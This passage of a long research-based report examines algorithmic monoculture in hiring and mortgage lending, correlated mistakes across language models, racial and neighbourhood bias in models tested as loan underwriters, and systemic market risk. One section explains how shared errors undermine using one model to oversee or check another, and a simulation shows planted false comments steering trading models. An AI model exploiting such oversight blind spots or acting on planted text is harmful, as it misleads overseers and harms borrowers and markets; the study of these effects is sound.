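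Creel also argues that only applicants who pass the screening stage, and so reach a person, have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that reaching a person is worth much to someone who does not get the job. They also reject the claim about chances, because a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began. This comparison fits applicants who can improve before they apply, but not someone whom a coding error would have excluded no matter what they did.

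**Agency and gaming.** If every firm uses the same algorithm, rejected applicants might have no way to learn from the rejection and do better next time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm responds to effort, and that the chance to keep trying elsewhere often favours people with money and time. Another worry is that a shared algorithm encourages people to raise their scores without becoming better applicants. But people can also game separate systems, by picking one firm and tailoring everything to its test. Hedden and Raghavan do not think these arguments favour either side overall, which seems right for mortgages too. Some loan officers found ways around DU's old restriction on high debt-to-income ratios (DTIs) and got loans for borrowers who turned out to be reasonable risks, but they could have used the same methods to disguise bad ones.

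Hedden and Raghavan accept that many independent judgments contain more information than one, but they think the models exaggerate the benefit. Human evaluators share prejudices, such as favouring attractive candidates, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Also, if everyone relies on one algorithm that overlooks good people, a firm can profit by choosing a different method that finds them.

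**Lost exploration.** In their view, perhaps the most compelling objection is that an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best may never gather the evidence that another is better. In their simplest model, people choose repeatedly between two options and see the results only of the option they pick. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, everyone may abandon it for good. Suppose a single group that shares all its information has a 10 per cent chance of doing this. If the same people split into two groups that learn separately, each with the same 10 per cent chance, both groups abandon the better option only 1 per cent of the time. In the other 99 per cent of cases, anyone who later looks at both groups' results can find out which option is better.

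In hiring, firms have to explore to some extent because they cannot all hire the same person. In simulations with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, firms with separate systems still hired better candidates and learned more than firms with an ordinary shared one.

Finally, Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can average all the separate ones. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose scores at each firm contained independent errors. The average of all the firms' scores picked the best candidates, separate scores came close behind, and a single unaveraged score shared by all firms did worst. Separate firms together have as much information as the average uses, but each decision draws on only a small part of it.

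### Does a mortgage work like a job?

Most of this defence depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because, roughly speaking, creditors "have a certain amount of money that they want to lend". But they concede that the argument changes if firms accept everyone above a fixed score, since more people then succeed when firms use separate algorithms. They set this case aside for hiring because separate algorithms would then somehow have to create extra jobs.

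Separate underwriting systems can create extra loans. DU checks each application against a standard, so approving one borrower does not take a place from another. The 2000 version of Freddie Mac's system accepted almost twice as many loans from the same group as the 1995 version did, and approvals rose after Fannie Mae loosened DU in 2017. DU's cutoff falls only when Fannie Mae decides to lower it, whereas the cutoff in Peng and Garg's model falls automatically when too many people fail.

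Lending still has limits. A bank that keeps its loans can run out of money to lend. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac raise money by selling securities to investors, so they have more room to expand. But if investors won't buy more of these securities at the current price, interest rates rise and some borrowers drop out. A mistaken approval could then push out a sound borrower elsewhere.

The supply of houses is a firmer limit. In a town with no new building, if a lender wrongly turns down one buyer, another gets the house, and the number of owners stays the same, as Peng and Garg would predict. The limit is not absolute, though. Builders responded very little to looser lending in the 1990s, but late in the decade landlords sold enough homes to owner-occupiers to increase the number of owners.

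Refinancing replaces the loan on a home the borrower already owns, so when lenders would not refinance the Zabriskies' mortgage because of the short-sale error, they did not free up a home for another family.

Eligibility for a Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac loan therefore works more like a fixed standard than a fixed pot of money, especially for refinancing. Home purchases in crowded cities fall somewhere between the two. So the objection to systemic exclusion is stronger for mortgages than Hedden and Raghavan allow.

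Two of their other replies are also weaker for mortgage lending. They expect lenders to end up exploring uncertain borrowers, just as employers have to hire people further down the list. But a lender applying a fixed standard never has to go further down the list, and it doesn't learn whether the people it rejects would have repaid. Differences between systems can provide this evidence. While Fannie Mae restricted loans with debt-to-income ratios between 45 and 50 per cent, Freddie Mac accepted them more freely, so its records could be used to check how such borrowers performed.

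They also expect a firm to profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. A mortgage lender could do this but might be unable to sell the loans, because the owner of the shared algorithm is also the main buyer. Raymond Rydman, one of the borrowers with a short sale, took a year to find a lender that used a different system.

Separate systems would have a drawback too, because they give unsound applicants more chances to be approved. Suppose 100 unsound applicants join the 1,000 sound ones, and each system wrongly approves them at the same rate as it wrongly rejects sound ones. With three separate systems, 27 of the 100 get a loan, compared with 4 under the shared system. Separate systems therefore produce 39 more good loans and 23 more bad ones. A default usually costs a lender much more than a good loan earns, so lenders could reasonably prefer the shared system, even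 though it would harm the 40 sound borrowers it shuts out.

### Lotteries and combined models

One proposed remedy is to make decisions partly random. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), by Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson, follows the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means giving everyone with a claim to a scarce good some chance of getting it. Jain, Creel and Wilson add that decision-makers who always choose the same people stop learning about the rest.

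How much accuracy is lost by using a lottery depends on who enters it. Suppose a lender has money for one more loan and two applicants, one with a 98 per cent chance of repaying and the other with a 90 per cent chance. If the lender always picks the safer applicant, the risk of default is 2 per cent. If it draws lots in proportion to their chances of repaying, the risk is 5.8 per cent. If the lender's model gave both applicants the same chance of repaying, drawing lots would lose no accuracy.

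Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness requires a lottery when one person has a stronger claim. They argue that even if it does, a system that gives everyone some chance is not always fairer. If two candidates should have 90 and 10 per cent chances of getting a job, giving it to the stronger candidate comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

Creel and Hellman favour a more careful form of randomisation. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Creel and Hellman propose keeping a set of these models and picking one at random for each decision. If half the models would reject a particular sound applicant, that person has a 1 in 8 chance of being rejected by three lenders in a row. If the lenders all used the same single model, either all three would reject the applicant or none would. Randomising this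 way hardly changes overall accuracy, but it cannot help someone whom every model in the set would reject, perhaps because the models all use the same faulty credit report.

Consistency is harder to preserve. Two applicants with identical finances could get different answers, and the lender could give the rejected one no reason except chance. A broker could also resubmit a weak application until it passed. An application with a 50 per cent chance on each attempt has an 88 per cent chance of at least one approval in three attempts. Fannie Mae could prevent this by drawing once per borrower and keeping the result, but every lender would then give that borrower the same answer again.

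Combining models has the opposite effects. If the three original lenders pooled their systems and took a majority vote, the combined system would make a mistake only when at least two of the three were wrong:

| | Mistaken rejections by each lender | Sound applicants who get no loan | Unsound applicants who get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate systems | 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| One better shared system | 4% | 4% | 4% |
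| Majority vote of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The vote is more accurate than any one system, and it improves on the better shared system in every column. But it still shuts out 28 times as many sound applicants as separate systems do, because applicants it rejects can't get a second opinion. These figures hold only if the three systems' mistakes are unrelated, since the vote can't correct a mistake that all three make.

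Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge the practical problems with combining systems. Someone has to collect every system's data and keep all the models working, even though each may add only a little. If the separate judgments come from people, asking all of them would defeat the purpose of automation. Combining only a few systems is easier. For example, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could require both Classic FICO and VantageScore for every loan instead of letting lenders choose between them.

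### What the models leave out

All these models simplify, and most assume that everyone applies everywhere and that making or refusing an offer takes no time or money. Hedden and Raghavan note that real hiring is slower and messier, and that firms with the same ranking may waste time pursuing the same people. Peng and Garg do not consider whether a shared algorithm spreads racial or social bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan study normal conditions to show that monoculture can do harm without a crisis, so their result does not measure the harm a crisis would do.

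For mortgages, the hiring models' most serious omission is that lending decisions change the risks lenders are trying to measure. In those models, a candidate is worth the same to a firm whatever other firms do, but mortgages all depend on house prices. If a shared system approves too many buyers, prices rise, and the loans look safer than they are because a borrower in trouble can sell at a profit. When lending tightens, prices can fall, and loans that were sound when lenders made them become risky.

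The invented couple borrowed $340,000 to buy a $440,000 house. They had a good credit score and a large down payment, and any of the systems in this section might have been right to approve them. If other people's defaults then pushed local prices down by 25 per cent, their house would be worth $330,000, which is $10,000 less than they owed.

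## Do foundation models make the same mistakes as one another?

The harm from a shared system depends on how much lenders' decisions would differ without it. If five banks built their tools on five different foundation models that all misread the same documents, applicants would gain very little from the variety. Researchers began studying these shared errors in 2022 with small models. They now have results for hundreds of language models, though few of those results concern loans.

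### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that when decision-makers build their systems from the same components, such as training data or a foundation model, those systems will fail the same people more often. To test this component-sharing hypothesis, they used a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

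A ratio of 1 means that total failure is as common as it would be by chance. In the previous section's example of three separate lenders, chance alone would leave 0.1 per cent of sound applicants without a loan. If the real figure were 2 per cent, the ratio would be 20.

Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio on three datasets used to study fairness. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups would miss some of it.

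The researchers adapted two foundation models to various tasks: CLIP, which processes images, and RoBERTa, an early language model. To their surprise, sharing a model did not always make outcomes more alike. Linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model, produced more uniform failures than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. A 2023 follow-up by Toups and colleagues reported homogeneous outcomes among machine-learning systems already in use.

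The ratio is hard to compare across generations of models because its maximum depends on accuracy. Two identical systems have a ratio of 5 if each fails 20 per cent of people, and a ratio of 20 if each fails 5 per cent.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so they match on 68 per cent. If each is right 95 per cent of the time instead, they match on 90.5 per cent.

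A standard measure, called error consistency, takes the agreement above this level as a fraction of the most there could be:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here is how it works for 100 yes-or-no questions when each model gets 20 wrong:

| Both wrong | Both right | Total agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | −0.25 |
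| 4 | 64 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 1 |

In the third row, the two models are wrong together three times as often as they would be by chance. When two models have the same error rate, as these do, this measure equals the correlation between their mistakes, which is c in the previous section's formula.

Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong but choose different answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the measure to count this as a disagreement. Suppose the questions in the third row had four options, and the models chose the same wrong answer on eight of the twelve they both missed. Observed agreement falls to 80 per cent, chance agreement is 65.3 per cent, and the score drops from 0.5 to 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so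 two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions do not count as complete opposites.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the answers of 349 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 71 from one run by Stanford, called HELM. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer much more often than random choice would produce:

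| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic architecture. On HELM, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation also increased a pair's agreement by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, the company mattered more than accuracy. One pair on HELM, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

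Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so the trend is unlikely to come from companies releasing several versions of one model. Using an unusual architecture did not seem to make a model's mistakes much less similar to those of other models.

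Hard questions could explain some of the agreement, since every model may choose the same plausible wrong answer. In an extreme case from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine. But Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend with capability. Errors in the answer key might explain part of that trend. If the key is wrong, the best models will all give the correct answer and the test will count it as a shared mistake.

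Because multiple-choice tests require an answer, they also hide an important difference in how often models guess when they could decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in autumn 2026 that leading models guessed on 4 to 59 per cent of the questions they could not answer correctly. If two models lack the same fact and one makes up an answer while the other declines to give one, only the first has made a mistake that could go unnoticed. Similarly, Freddie Mac's system handled apparent foreclosures better than Fannie Mae's because it prompted the lender to investigate.

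### From shared errors to shared rejections

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from each model's score, so any quirk in the human's judgment looks like an error the models share.

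The researchers then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the employers used one model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview. If 20 employers each ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get none. If 20 employers used different language models, about 20 per cent would get none. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected by every employer, but left it far higher than independent decisions would. Some of the applicants rejected by every employer may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

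When each employer could hire only one person, employers did best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection of models did, but their accuracy made up for the lost variety. An employer would have little reason to choose an older, more unusual model just to improve applicants' chances elsewhere.

### Using one model to check another

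A lender might use a second model to review the first one's approvals. This works only if the second model rejects some of the bad loans that the first accepts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often it fails. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ the correlation between those mistakes. Then

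chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a lender uses two models, and each accepts 20 per cent of bad loans. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of bad loans. If the lender replaces the second model with a less similar one and the correlation falls to 0.26, this share falls to 8.2 per cent. But if the replacement is also less accurate and accepts 26 per cent of bad loans, the share goes back up to 9.8 per cent.

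The study measured those correlations in 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five families. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose slightly. These figures come from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Errors in the models' written answers were about as correlated.

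Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The check cannot detect a shared mistake when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. For example, two models that both mistook a short sale for a foreclosure could accept "this was a foreclosure" and reject the opposite every time.

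The open-weight models in that study are smaller or older than the best current ones. For stronger models, Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the usual formula for averaging correlated votes would imply a correlation of about 0.44. Any number of such judges would then be equivalent to at most about 2.3 independent ones. The newest models therefore appear to share many mistakes, although a test of judging does not show how they would treat borrowers.

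### Language models as loan underwriters

Researchers have tested how language models respond to loan applications because lenders use AI to read documents and assess risk. Lenders do not normally let a language model decide on a mortgage by itself, and specialised statistical models usually predict default better from tables of figures.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all available by spring 2024, on six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications. The versions described the applicant as Black or white and gave a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The models recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

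The models' approval rates differed widely. An older version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58 per cent of applications, GPT-4 Turbo approved 91 per cent, and Meta's smaller Llama 3 model approved all of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller Llama 3 therefore disagreed on 42 per cent of applications. This variety would prevent anyone from being rejected everywhere if one lender used the smaller Llama 3, but a model that approves everyone is useless for underwriting.

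Approval rates also cannot show whether two models reject the same people. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 9 per cent of applications and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected 42 per cent. If their decisions were unrelated, both would reject about 4 per cent of applications, but the actual share could be anything up to 9 per cent.

The models were much more alike in their treatment of race. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and most approved them less often. With GPT-4 Turbo, the gap was 8.5 percentage points in approvals and 0.35 points in interest rates. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, a presentation by the same team (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), compares that approval gap to the effect of a 120-point fall in credit score, with an average of about 52 points across the models. The gap was widest for applicants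 with low credit scores, so a borrower with weak credit could face the same bias at several lenders using different models.

Lenders would not normally give a model the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested names that Americans associate with Black or white people. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.1 points.

Newer experiments give less uniform results. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found no racial gap in approvals. The models still carried information about race internally, and when the researchers altered it, the Google and Qwen models' decisions shifted in opposite directions. Models that make the same decisions may therefore behave differently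 after an update.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 8,373 applications that lenders had rejected in 2023. Each model received every application twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once with a nearby, mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. The borrower's finances stayed the same. For applications from mainly Hispanic areas of New York, Meta's Llama 3.1 rejected 54.7 per cent with the original neighbourhood and 34 per cent with the white one. Mistral, a French model, showed almost no gap in its decisions.

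Llama 3.1 was also one of the models that treated Black and white names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's study. The results may differ because the neighbourhood study gave the models the share of minority residents outright but left out the credit score, so they had less financial information. A model can pass one test for bias and fail another, and two lenders using the same model could get different results because their application forms differ.

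The reasons for rejection differed too. When Mistral rejected both versions of an application from a mainly Hispanic area of New York, it gave the reason "other" for 51 per cent of the original versions and 8 per cent of the white-neighbourhood versions. That reason is hard to dispute. The Llama models more often cited the collateral, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. A lender that switched from Llama to Mistral might remove most of the gap in rejections and still give applicants from some areas worse explanations.

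### Can users of one model get different answers?

A bank that cannot change its foundation model can still change the instructions it gives the model. Bowen and colleagues added one sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which eliminated the racial gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by 60 per cent. A sentence about complying with fair-lending law worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70 per cent and the interest-rate gap by about 30 per cent.

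The same approach was unreliable in the neighbourhood study. This table gives the average gap in rejection rates between minority and white neighbourhoods, in percentage points:

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
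| Mistral | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

An instruction that halved the gap in one model slightly widened it in another. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the prompt format most of the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Larger models might also follow them better. Still, banks that copied "safe" wording from one another could not assume it would have the same effect on each bank's system.

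These experiments show that prompts can change a model's decisions, but to avoid a monoculture, different lenders' systems must stop making mistakes about the same people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that found that changing the prompt or the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) did not restore the variety missing from a single model's answers.

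Borderline cases are different, because the same model may give different decisions on the same request. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) began by looking for such requests. The Chinese model DeepSeek approved 65 requests in one, two or three of four trial decisions. Over 34 more decisions on each, it approved 24 of the 65 between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Two lenders using the same model could therefore give a borderline applicant different answers by chance, with much the same benefits and limits as the lotteries that some philosophers recommend.

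Fine-tuning goes further than a prompt because it changes the model itself. Llama Open Finance is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for financial work. Its gap between neighbourhoods was smaller than the original's but larger than Qwen's or Mistral's. It also developed a problem that the original did not have. When it rejected both versions of an application from a mainly Hispanic area of Georgia, it cited a lack of cash for 50 per cent of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 19 per cent of the white-neighbourhood ones. Fine-tuning changed some of the model's mistakes but did not remove the bias it inherited from Llama 3.1. This is only one example, and a lender that fine-tuned on its own repayment records might do better.

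### What new data can fix

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how far a developer can avoid shared mistakes in principle. The developer has one set of training data and must produce several accurate models, one for each decision-maker, while making it unlikely that every model is wrong about the same person.

It can be proved that in some cases only more data will keep all the models from failing on the same people. Suppose one sound borrower in 1,000 has an unusual income pattern. If the training data consist of 1,000 randomly chosen records, there is a 37 per cent chance that they include no such borrower. Every model trained on those records may then reject these borrowers, and training more models on the same records adds no information about this group. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. In general, the amount of data must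 grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the highest acceptable chance that all the models fail.

Other mistakes come from random choices during training, such as the order in which a model sees the data. In that case, training several models on the same data with different random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods that are pointwise replicable, which means that if the random choices stay fixed, a new sample of data rarely changes the prediction about a given person. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about that person, k the number of models, and r the chance that two samples lead to different predictions. For q below one half, most samples of data satisfy

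chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √r)ᵏ

If q is 10 per cent and r is 1 per cent, the limit for three models is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The limit holds for at least 90 per cent of possible samples, and in the rest all three models may still fail together. Giving each model its own full-sized sample would reduce the chance that all three fail together to 0.1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate data are usually the better choice, because replicable methods also need a lot of data.

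The proofs assume yes-or-no decisions, a definite right answer for each person, and records drawn independently from the population the models will be used on. Mortgage lending fits these assumptions imperfectly. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on later events, and lenders have no repayment records for the people they rejected. An unusual group might be missing from every lender's repayment records because every lender has always rejected it, and collecting five times as many records of the same kind would not fix that.

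The part of the paper most relevant to foundation models is about shared pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Suppose one base model in ten has a flaw that makes 80 per cent of the lending systems built on it wrongly reject a certain creditworthy borrower, while 2 per cent of the systems built on the other nine do so. A lender that picks a base model at random has a 9.8 per cent chance of rejecting this borrower. If three lenders pick separately, the chance that all three reject the borrower is about 0.1 per cent. If all three independently fine-tune the same randomly chosen base model, the chance is 5.1 per cent.

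Fine-tuning helps a little in this example, since three lenders using the faulty base model do not always fail together. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot in the base model. Choosing different base models would help more, though less than the 0.1 per cent figure implies. That figure is based on the assumption that separately built models have unrelated blind spots, but the leading developers all train on large parts of the same internet.

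## Could dependence on a few foundation models cause failures across a whole system?

A mistake shared by many institutions' models can endanger the whole system when the institutions act on it at about the same time, for example by selling the same asset and pushing down its price for everyone else who owns it. If five banks' models misjudge the same kind of borrower, each bank may lose only a little money. Institutions with a common supplier can also fail together even when none of their models is wrong, because the supplier may change or withdraw the model, or an attacker may find a weakness that can be exploited at every customer.

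### Few suppliers, mostly in supporting roles

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites two measures of concentration. StatCounter, a web-analytics company, put one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use at 80.5 per cent in September 2026. According to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, three providers received 88 per cent of spending by businesses building directly on foundation models in December 2025.

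Economists often summarise market shares by squaring each one and adding the results. A single supplier scores 1 and ten equal suppliers score 0.1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated:

| Market | Suppliers' shares (%) | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots, September 2026 | 80.5, 10.9, 5.9, 1.8, 1.0 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
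| Business spending, December 2025 | 40, 27, 21, and 12 for the rest | 0.28 | 3.6 |

The second row matters more for banks, but its data is a year old. Kohli thinks the consumer figure is too low because several chatbots run on the same model.

Models are also only one part of the AI supply chain. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer. Two banks that use models from different developers may still rent computers from the same cloud company.

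The tasks that institutions give the models are harder to measure. In October 2025 the FSB found that institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, with "apparently limited use for critical functions". The FSB's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes banks moving quickly in fraud detection and document processing but more carefully in core financial decisions. Much of the AI that banks use to assess credit risk, and that trading firms use to choose investments, is older machine learning, not foundation models.

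No one appears to have counted the institutions that let a foundation model make the final decision. The FSB has suggested that authorities start tracking how much financial firms automate their decisions. Private investors may have gone further than institutions. In a March 2026 Investing.com survey of 938 American investors, cited by Kohli, 62 per cent said they used AI tools for investment decisions, though only 22 per cent used them to help manage a portfolio.

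### When similar decisions move prices

If many investors sell the same shares for the same reason, the price falls, which can make others sell. This has happened without foundation models. Kohli recounts that in October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion under "portfolio insurance", a set of formulas for selling shares as prices dropped, and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling. In August 2007, funds that traded by statistical rules and held similar shares sold them at the same time.

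To find out whether language models would behave this way, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divided each model's trades into two parts:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part pushes the price towards the true value, and λ measures how strongly the model reacts to the gap. The remainder is everything else, such as a response to recent price trends or to what analysts think. If different models' remainders are unrelated, they cancel out when many models trade. If they are correlated, some of the effect stays however many models there are:

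variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's remainder, ρ is the average correlation between models, and N is the number of models. As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the second does not change.

The researchers gave seven models 64 invented market situations, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each situation, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and the part that averaging could not remove was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table shows what this does, with a single model's variance set at 100:

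| Models averaged | Variance if remainders were unrelated | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 74 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 54 |
| 100 | 1 | 48 |

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more suppliers would not address the main cause of the correlation.

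That conclusion needs more evidence. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so at most three pairs among the seven models in this test could share a supplier. Comparing three same-supplier pairs with eighteen mixed pairs could easily miss a real difference. The paper's own theory also implies that mixing suppliers removes the correlation that comes from a common design and leaves only the correlation that comes from common information.

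The remainder can also be correlated without the models sharing a mistake. If two models both trade less in a volatile market, the method counts this as correlation, even though trading less may be sensible. More capable models may respond more consistently in such conditions. Still, the finding agrees with the evidence from test questions, where stronger models also made more similar errors.

#### A simulated market with one false story

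Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random, and the proportions of the two varied. Separate sets of simulations used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

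The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders. With no random traders left, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the true value. Models that behave alike can therefore make a market work better when they are right.

In the last experiment, every trader read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the reported value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Suppose the true value has risen to 120 and the price is still 100. A trader who trusts the report buys, while one who believes the comments puts the value between 92 and 96 and sells. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Gemini traded in the right direction 68 per cent of the time, Haiku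 54 per cent and Sonnet 42 per cent, whereas all three had done so every time when the comments were mixed and harmless.

This is good evidence that a false story can make a helpful group of models harmful, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The three models differed in caution as well as capability, and no simulation included models from more than one company. The models also saw comments with instructions to trade on the lower value, and no opposing comments. In a real market, some traders would probably have ignored the story and bought from the models at a profit.

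#### A simulation of AI wealth advice

Kohli's simulation, from October 2026, deals with AI advisers that manage savings for many clients. They invest in 20 large American companies, with share returns drawn from 1990 to 2022. An adviser's view of a share has one part common to all AI suppliers, one part common to the clients of the same supplier, and one part specific to the client. Kohli shows that a very large number of such advisers has only as much variety as a small number of independent investors:

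effective number = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (s + (1 − s) × H)]

Here h is the personal part of the views, s is the share of the rest that is common to all suppliers, and H is the concentration score from the first table. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes s = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. The formula gives 2.0 investors at the concentration of consumer chatbots, 2.7 at that of business spending, and only 3.5 even with countless tiny suppliers.

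In the simulation, this did not cause market-wide crashes, because a view that one company will do better than another moves money from one share to the other and hardly affects the market as a whole. The large falls came from automatic risk rules. Half the advisers cut their clients' shareholdings when prices became volatile, and 30 per cent used a rule that halved those holdings after a 15 per cent loss. Because the advisers checked these rules every day and traded immediately, they all sold together.

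Kohli measured the fall in the market that the advisers caused over five days, and looked at the level that only the worst 1 per cent of periods exceeded. With 5 per cent of the market in the advisers' hands, it was 1.4 per cent. An older kind of automated adviser, with the same views but monthly reviews, caused falls only about half to two-thirds as large. These are the remedies that Kohli tested:

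| Remedy | Change in the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI suppliers | No change |
| Random variation added to each adviser's views | 0 to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the advisers' total trading when it surges | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, whereas random variation in views made clients trade constantly and left them worse off. Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI advisers holding 10 per cent of the market. The advisers deepened the 40 per cent fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, but by only about 2.5 points with the combined remedy. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the low slightly shallower because they had sold early and bought back before the decline ended.

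The two simulations are not independent, since Kohli's correlation comes from Ross and colleagues. Kohli's advisers are programs that follow fixed rules, not language models, and the result about suppliers depends partly on how those programs generate opinions. Opinions about separate companies largely cancel out, but a model's advice to everyone to sell all their shares would not.

Simulations like these can show, under stated assumptions, that a mechanism works and which remedy works better. They cannot show how often a false story would reach most models, how many firms would let the models trade on it, or how other investors would respond. Kohli acknowledges that large-scale data on trading by AI advisers do not yet exist.

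### When a supplier changes the model

An update to a shared foundation model can make many institutions change their decisions in the same week. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a correction that raises the estimated flood risk in one region. Several insurers that use the model might then increase their reserves or reduce their cover there at the same time.

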